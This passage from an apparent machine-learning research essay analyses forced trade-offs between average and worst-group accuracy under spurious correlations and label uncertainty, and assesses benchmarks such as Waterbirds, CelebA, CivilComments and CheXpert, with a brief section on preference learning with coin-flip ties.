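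The frontier is also curved, unlike Colored MNIST's, which is straight. At $m = 2$, a classifier that shifts its threshold by half of $k$ has 98.9% average and 94.9% worst-group accuracy. Its average accuracy is 0.3 points lower than that of the classifier with the highest average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is more than 5 points higher. Every classifier on the frontier has the highest average accuracy for some reliability of the cue between 50% and 95%. For the half-shift classifier, that would be when the cue matched the label 81% of the time.

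Spurious features can also vary in strength. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) models each group as a cloud of points whose centre is the sum of a core part that depends on the label and a spurious part that depends on the attribute. The linear classifier with the best worst-group accuracy uses only the core direction. If the minority groups were absent, the ideal classifier would use both directions, each weighted by its strength. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) adds the case where only the minority groups exist, and the best weight on the spurious feature then has the opposite sign.

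With a core strength of 2 and a spurious strength of 1, the classifier that is best for the majority scores 98.7% on the majority and 91.0% on the minority, while the classifier that uses only the core feature scores 97.7% on each. The best linear classifier for a mixture of the two groups still gives the spurious feature some weight, as *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes in its analysis of a similar model.

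Some of the theory about spurious correlations assumes a core feature near the noisy end of this range. In their 2020 analysis of overparameterised models, Sagawa and colleagues assume the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. In their counting example, the core feature is wrong for 16% of examples, which corresponds to the row for $m = 1$, where the forced trade-off is very large. Their explanation of memorisation may still apply to clear photographs, but the size of the trade-off in their model does not.

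### Preferences as uncertain labels

Preference learning trains a language model on judges' choices between pairs of responses. Judges are inconsistent, so the label would be uncertain even if the quality of both responses were known perfectly. Features such as length can also predict a judge's choice without making a response better.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study a remedy for such features. They add ties, which are pairs of responses with the same core features but different spurious ones, and pick the winner of each by a coin flip. Because the spurious features don't predict the flips, relying on them increases the model's average loss on the ties, so training reduces that reliance. The paper is mainly about which ties to choose when only a few can be used, but the figures below come from training on all of them.

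The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In a synthetic task, every response has a hidden utility that ten core and ten spurious features reflect with noise, and a simulated judge prefers the better response with a probability that grows with the gap in utility. In a hotel task, the judge's preference depends on price, distance, star rating and a random term, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, merely go along with it. In an emoji task, the safe response of each pair always wins and usually contains more blue diamonds. They measured accuracy both on the training distribution and on a "clean" one where the spurious features have no relation to the preference. Accuracies are in per cent:

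| Task | Training distribution, no ties | Training distribution, with ties | Clean distribution, no ties | Clean distribution, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 86.0 | 84.2 | 71.0 | 81.1 |
| Hotels | 97.8 | 97.9 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| Emojis | 96.1 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 84.0 |

In the synthetic task, the core features determine a response's utility only up to an error of half a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, the best rule that uses them alone agrees with the judge about 83% of the time. The model trained without ties reaches 86.0% on the training distribution, so any model that ignores the spurious features has to lose around three points there. The reported loss is only 1.8 points because the model trained with ties still uses the spurious features a little. If it ignored them, its accuracy would be the same on both distributions, but it is 84.2% on the training distribution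 and 81.1% on the other.

On the hotel task, the remedy does not reduce average accuracy. The task includes only pairs of hotels whose utilities differ clearly, so price, distance and stars nearly always determine which is better.

The 3.5 points lost on the emoji task are weaker evidence of a forced trade-off. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one response was safe and the annotations agreed on it, so a careful reader could nearly always tell which response should be preferred. The model is small, with about a billion parameters, and even after training with ties it picks the safe response only 84.0% of the time on the clean distribution. A model that recognised unsafe responses more reliably would need the diamonds less. The loss also depends on how training proceeds. Continuing from the model trained without ties, instead of starting afresh, kept 96.4% accuracy on the training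 distribution but reached only 81.7% on the clean one.

### Whether using the cue is a mistake

Descriptions of Colored MNIST usually treat any use of colour as an error. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a training method for shifted data, says that a model should ideally ignore colour and accept 75% accuracy, because the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the test set. On images like those in training, ignoring colour would lower accuracy by ten points.

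The argument for ignoring the spurious cue is that its future reliability is unknown. In the two-cue model, a classifier that follows this cue in a share $t$ of disagreements has an average accuracy of $p + t(r' - p)$ on a new distribution where the cue is right with probability $r'$. If $r'$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the average can fall as low as $p(1-t)$, which is the worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy therefore can't fall below worst-group accuracy on any mix of the groups, and the core rule has the highest minimum. Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general result for squared error. Under their assumptions, predicting from the core feature alone minimises the highest error across all possible environments. One assumption is that the spurious feature adds nothing to the core feature in at least one of these environments.

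Such a guarantee is worth having if the cue may fail, but otherwise it lowers average accuracy needlessly. In Colored MNIST, following the colour gives higher average accuracy whenever the colour will match the label more than 75% of the time. In the model with a core feature of clarity 2, the classifier tuned to a 95% cue beats the core rule as long as the cue's reliability stays above about 80%. A designer with good grounds to expect such reliability can reasonably use the cue, although nearly all the extra mistakes then fall on the minority groups. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do and to whom, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

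Training data alone may not reveal how reliable a feature is. Invariant risk minimisation treats colour as unreliable in Colored MNIST because its correlation with the label differs between the two training sets. But in both sets colour predicts the label better than digit shape, which matches it 75% of the time, and neither set shows that the colour correlation will reverse.

A classifier could also relearn what the cue means after the distribution has changed. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a method for doing this without new labels when the core and spurious features are independent given the label. The method uses predictions from the core feature in place of the missing labels, then corrects for their known error rate.

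Colored MNIST shows why the correction matters. In the test set, only 10% of the images in a given colour have the label that this colour indicated in training. The digit rule, which is right 75% of the time, assigns that label to 30% of them, because

$$0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.30.$$

Taken at face value, this suggests that the reversed colour is right 70% of the time, less than the digit's 75%, so the classifier would keep following the digit. Solving the equation for the unknown share recovers the 10%, which means the reversed colour is right 90% of the time. A classifier that followed it would average 90% on the test set, 15 points more than the digit rule. Its worst-group accuracy would still be zero, because it would be wrong on every image whose colour fits the old pattern.

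Whether relying on a cue is a mistake therefore depends on where the label comes from. In the version of Colored MNIST without flips, the digit determines every label, so a network that follows the colour against a legible digit is wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* makes a similar distinction in its closing dialogue between two fictional students. When several people label a picture by looking at it, they say, the label is close to a fixed function of the picture. A tumour biopsy result is not a function of the patient's X-ray, since two patients with identical X-rays can have different results. In such cases, other information about the patient may be legitimate evidence, even if its relation to the disease differs between hospitals.

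## Which benchmarks meet the condition

How certain a label is depends on how it was produced. Waterbirds labels are assigned from the recorded species using a list. CelebA's hair labels come from people judging photographs, and CivilComments labels come from crowd workers' votes. The labels in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, come from radiologists' written reports. Waterbirds is therefore the most likely to have a core feature that fully predicts the label, and CheXpert is probably the least likely.

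### Waterbirds

The premise could still fail in Waterbirds if species records put some birds in the wrong class or if some birds are hidden in their pictures. An estimated 4% of the source collection's species labels are wrong, but that estimate doesn't show how many of the errors label a landbird as a waterbird. The accuracy of trained networks gives a tighter limit on these problems. A ConvNeXt network classifies at least 97.2% of every group correctly, which it could hardly do if more than about 3% of the labels in any group were unpredictable.

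Label errors at that rate would not force a trade-off. The backgrounds follow the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, so the two-cue model applies. The bird matches the recorded label at least 97% of the time and the background matches it 95% of the time, so a classifier that follows the bird gets the highest average and worst-group accuracy.

Unclear pictures would force a larger trade-off. If all of the network's remaining errors came from birds too small or blurred to identify, then under the model of a core feature of varying clarity, a classifier that uses only the bird would score 97.2% on both average and worst-group accuracy. The classifier with the highest average accuracy would score 99.0% on average and 87.3% on the worst group. The forced loss of average accuracy in Waterbirds is therefore between zero and about two points. Group DRO lowers a ResNet-50's average accuracy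 by 4.6 points relative to ERM, so more than half of that loss is avoidable.

### CelebA

A commercial company labelled CelebA, and the dataset's creators did not describe how the labelling was done. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently judged 1,000 cropped faces and disagreed about blond hair on 101 of them, compared with 3 for eyeglasses. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images in CelebA. In 112 of these pairs, one copy is labelled blond and the other not blond.

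The duplicates give an estimate of the best possible average accuracy. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that picture $x$ receives the label "blond". Two independent labels for the same picture differ with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. The best guess at a single label is wrong with probability $\min(\theta, 1-\theta)$, and

$$\theta(1-\theta) \;\le\; \min(\theta, 1-\theta) \;\le\; 2\theta(1-\theta).$$

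The lowest possible error is therefore between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. With a disagreement rate of 2.2%, the best classifier would have an average accuracy between 97.8% and 98.9%. ERM networks average about 95.5%, so some of their errors are avoidable. This estimate assumes that the company labelled the two copies independently. If one person labelled all the pictures of a celebrity in a row, the copies' labels would match more often than independent labels, and the true accuracy ceiling would be lower.

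The same inequality applied to the two annotators would put the accuracy ceiling between 90% and 95%, but trained networks already exceed it. The annotators probably drew the line between blond and light brown in different places. A network can learn the line used in CelebA's labels, so this kind of disagreement need not limit accuracy.

The effect on the worst group depends on which pictures have wrong labels. CelebA's test set labels 180 of its 7,715 men as blond. If 1.1% of all pictures were mislabelled at random, a classifier that was always right about hair would score 53% on those 180 by the ceiling formula, and no classifier could have a worst-group accuracy above 68%. The best networks exceed 92%, so the errors can't be spread this way. By the same calculation, at most about 15 of the 180 can be randomly mislabelled dark-haired men.

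Uncertainty about how to label borderline hair fits the evidence better, and it can still force a trade-off. Suppose that 1% of the men in the test set, about 77, have hair that the company's staff would call blond 30% of the time. About 23 of them are then labeled "blond". The classifier with the highest average accuracy calls all 77 "not blond", so it misclassifies 23 of the 180 blond men and loses 13 points of accuracy on that group. Calling all 77 "blond" recovers those points but adds a net 31 errors in 19,962 images, which lowers average accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A trade-off of this kind would greatly affect worst-group accuracy but explain almost none of the two or three points of average accuracy that group DRO loses.

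Not every labelling error has this effect. Puli and colleagues show pictures of blond people whom CelebA records as not blond, but these pictures fall in groups of thousands, so they barely change any group's accuracy. The errors to look for are people recorded as blond who are not. Wu and colleagues audited 12 attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded blond hair. In 11 of the 12, the rarer value had the higher error rate. For example, 43% of the faces recorded as bald were not bald, while only 0.4% of those recorded as not bald were mislabelled. Blond hair is rare among men, so the label "blond" is most suspect there.

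The audit also covered gender, and 4.2% of the faces recorded as male turned out to be women. A blond woman recorded as a man is counted in the smallest group, blond men, but a network that relies on gender still labels her hair correctly. Such errors make ERM look more robust than it is, but they don't force a trade-off, because her hair label is right. Separately, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender label reinforces harmful views.

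### MultiNLI and CivilComments

For MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label. The label records what the writer intended, and another reader may judge the pair differently. If a pair could be either neutral or a contradiction, a "never" in the second sentence makes contradiction more likely, because writers often used such words to write contradictions. The meaning of the sentences is therefore a noisy core feature, and a classifier that ignores the negation words loses some average accuracy.

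That loss is probably small, because only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. If a tenth of these were ambiguous, ignoring the cue could lower average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, could lose much more because it makes up only about a tenth of the negation pairs. The best networks in the earlier comparison average 90% accuracy. Measuring how much of the remaining 10% is disagreement between readers would require repeated judgements of the same pairs.

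In CivilComments, several crowd workers judge each comment, and the recorded label is "toxic" if at least half of them call it toxic. The label is reliable when nearly all readers would agree, but otherwise it depends partly on which workers judge the comment. If ten people judge a comment that 40% of all readers would call toxic, at least five will call it toxic 37% of the time, so another panel could easily produce a different label. Even a comment that 30% of readers find toxic would be labeled toxic 15% of the time.

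Split votes alone can force a trade-off. For example, a set of 1,000 comments might include 50 that every reader finds toxic, 850 that no reader finds toxic, and 100 that 40% of readers find toxic. About 37 of those 100 would be labeled "toxic".

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Accuracy on comments labelled toxic | Accuracy on comments labelled not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls no close case toxic | 96.3% | 57.7% | 100% |
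| Calls 86% of close cases toxic, at random | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

The first classifier has the highest possible average accuracy, and the second has the highest possible worst-group accuracy. The example doesn't involve demographic identities. On the real benchmark, group DRO similarly raises BERT's worst-group accuracy by about 14 points and lowers its average accuracy by about three. This similarity doesn't prove that close votes cause the real loss, but it means that a loss of this size could be partly unavoidable.

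The identity mention is also hard to separate from the core feature. The same sentence can be an insult about one group and a harmless remark about another, so a classifier that ignored the identity would misclassify some comments.

### CheXpert

CheXpert's labels come from radiologists' reports. A radiologist may know the patient's history or have an earlier X-ray for comparison, so the image alone may not determine the label. In the benchmark version, the task is to predict whether there is any finding, and Bell and colleagues list race and gender as the spurious features. When the image is ambiguous, these attributes may help predict the label because disease rates differ between groups of patients, and this can force a trade-off.

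Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case where the extra information is useless in practice. In one dataset, many X-rays of a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which a doctor inserts after the diagnosis. If the collapse is hard to see, using the tube as a cue raises average accuracy on that dataset. But the patients who most need the classifier are those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed, and they have no tube.

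In tests by Bell and colleagues, the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.1% on CheXpert. It's unclear from this figure how much of the shortfall is unavoidable, because it reflects ambiguity in the images, errors in turning reports into labels, and ordinary failures of the network.

### Three tests of a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues started from the observation that benchmarks disagree about which method is best. The top method on Waterbirds, DFR, comes second to last on NICO++, a set of photographs of common objects in settings such as grass or water. They propose three tests:

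1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should produce clearly different accuracies for different groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a measure of similarity, and for this they define a statistic $K$. They train one network with ERM and another with the loss reweighted by group, then compare how probable each network makes the correct labels in the worst test group:

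$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging a model from using the spurious feature helps the worst group a lot. As a check, $K$ was measured on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when the link between bird and background was strengthened and when noise was added to the birds, and it fell when noise was added to the backgrounds.

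Noise on the birds makes the core feature less clear, which should also enlarge the forced trade-off. But $K$ can't separate the forced part of the trade-off from the avoidable part, because it compares two trained networks without measuring the best possible classifier. Colored MNIST has a large forced trade-off by design, and its $K$ is 0.80. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32 and CelebA 2.39, although their forced losses of average accuracy are probably small. The high values for these two mostly reflect how badly ERM does on a small group that a better classifier can handle.

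ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, fails all three tests. Under ERM, its accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across groups, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. It has no background labels, so its groups are just its classes. A network could rely heavily on the background without this showing up in the group accuracies.

MultiNLI passes the tests of ERM failure and discriminative power but fails convergent validity. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the convergent validity test compares MultiNLI mostly with image benchmarks, even though Bell and colleagues say that values of $K$ from an image network and a language model can't be compared. Colored MNIST passes all three tests even with a quarter of its labels random, so passing is no evidence that the core feature determines the label.

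### Accuracy on the line

Another group of researchers judges benchmarks by a different standard, which seems to conflict with a fully predictive core feature. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. Formally, there is a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

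$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with a strong positive line is a poor test of reliance on spurious features. If such features did harm on the shifted data, models that exploit them should gain accuracy in one place and lose it in the other. Their audit found that most leading benchmarks still show the positive line. An earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition for a good test: the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data, or become weak enough.

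The two-cue model shows what "weak enough" means. In this model, a network reads the core feature correctly with probability $p$ and follows the cue in a fraction $t$ of the cases where the two disagree. Its average accuracy on the training distribution is $p + t(r-p)$, where $r$ is the cue's reliability there. On the shifted data, where the cue's reliability is $r'$, its average accuracy is $p + t(r'-p)$.

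Networks that differ only in how well they read the core feature line up positively, since both accuracies rise with $p$. Networks that differ only in their reliance on the cue line up negatively if

$$r' < p < r.$$

A benchmark with a fully predictive core feature can meet this condition, but only while networks predict the label less accurately from the core feature than from the cue. In Waterbirds, $r$ is 95%. The ResNet-50 that scored 94% on grey backgrounds falls just below that, which fits the inverse relation that Teney and colleagues found with the same kind of network. ConvNeXt, at 97% or more, lies above it. Among networks that accurate, relying on the background lowers both average and worst-group accuracy, so the two should rise together again even though the data haven't changed. In Colored MNIST, no network can exceed $p$ = 75% using the digit alone, while the colour is right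 85% of the time in training, so better networks can't remove the inverse relation.

If the standard had to hold for the best possible classifiers, it would select benchmarks with a forced trade-off. But a benchmark can meet it for the networks people actually train even when the core feature is fully predictive, in which case a perfect classifier has the highest possible average and worst-group accuracy.

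In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per benchmark and searched the shifted test set for a large subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They chose each subset using some of the models and checked it on others. On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In CivilComments, they found a negative correlation on about 25,000 of 52,823 comments. Random subsets of the same benchmarks kept the positive correlation.

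The researchers attribute these subsets to spurious features, but disputed labels could produce the same pattern. On a wrongly labelled example, a correct prediction counts as an error, so better models score lower. A minority of such examples could turn the correlation negative in a large subset if nearly all models get the rest right. As evidence against this, they point out that the examples most models get wrong show only a weak correlation. That check doesn't cover close cases, on which models disagree. Both CivilComments and the chest X-rays probably contain many of these.

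### Measuring the forced part

For CelebA, rechecking the labels of the 180 blond men in the test set would answer much of the question. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* looked for naturally occurring label errors in ten common benchmark datasets of images, text and audio. Wu and colleagues checked 60,858 images by hand to correct one CelebA attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, across the whole dataset. Their reviewers could also answer that the information was not visible, and did so for 797 images. Giving reviewers the same option for Waterbirds would provide a direct count of the hidden birds.

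Human accuracy in each group would show a level of accuracy that a classifier can reach in principle. If people scored 99% in every group, any forced trade-off could be at most one percentage point. A low human score would prove less, because a network may recognise bird species better than most people. People may also rely on the background, so the test should include pictures with the background removed.

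Repeated annotation can trace the whole frontier without training a network. With many independent labels for each test example $x$, one can estimate $\theta(x)$, the share of annotators who choose label 1. Every classifier on the frontier predicts 1 when $\theta(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_a$ that depends on the value $a$ of the spurious feature. Setting every threshold to one half gives the highest average accuracy, and varying the thresholds gives the other points. When $\theta(x)$ is near one half, the estimate has a typical error of 16 percentage points with ten labels and 5 with a hundred. The new annotators must work under the same conditions as the original ones, which for CheXpert means new reports from radiologists with the same access to the patient's records.

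The table shows whether each benchmark likely meets the condition. The values of $K$ come from Bell and colleagues and are comparable only among the image benchmarks or between the two text benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What fixes the label | Doubt about the label | $K$ | Forced trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Recorded species and a list | Unpredictable for at most about 3% of any group | 1.32 | None, or up to about two points of average accuracy |
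| CelebA | An annotator's view of the hair | Labels differ in 2.2% of duplicate pairs | 2.39 | Small on average, possibly many points for blond men |
| MultiNLI | The writer's intention | Readers may disagree with the writer | −0.15 | Probably small on average, unknown for the smallest group |
| CivilComments | A vote of crowd workers | Close votes could go either way | 1.00 | Probably large for comments labelled toxic |
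| CheXpert | A radiologist's report | The image may not settle it | 1.35 | Probably large, size unknown |
| Colored MNIST | The digit, then a random flip | A quarter of labels flipped by design | 0.80 | Large and known exactly |
| ImageNetBG | The object in the photograph | Probably little | −0.01 | Not measurable without records of the background |
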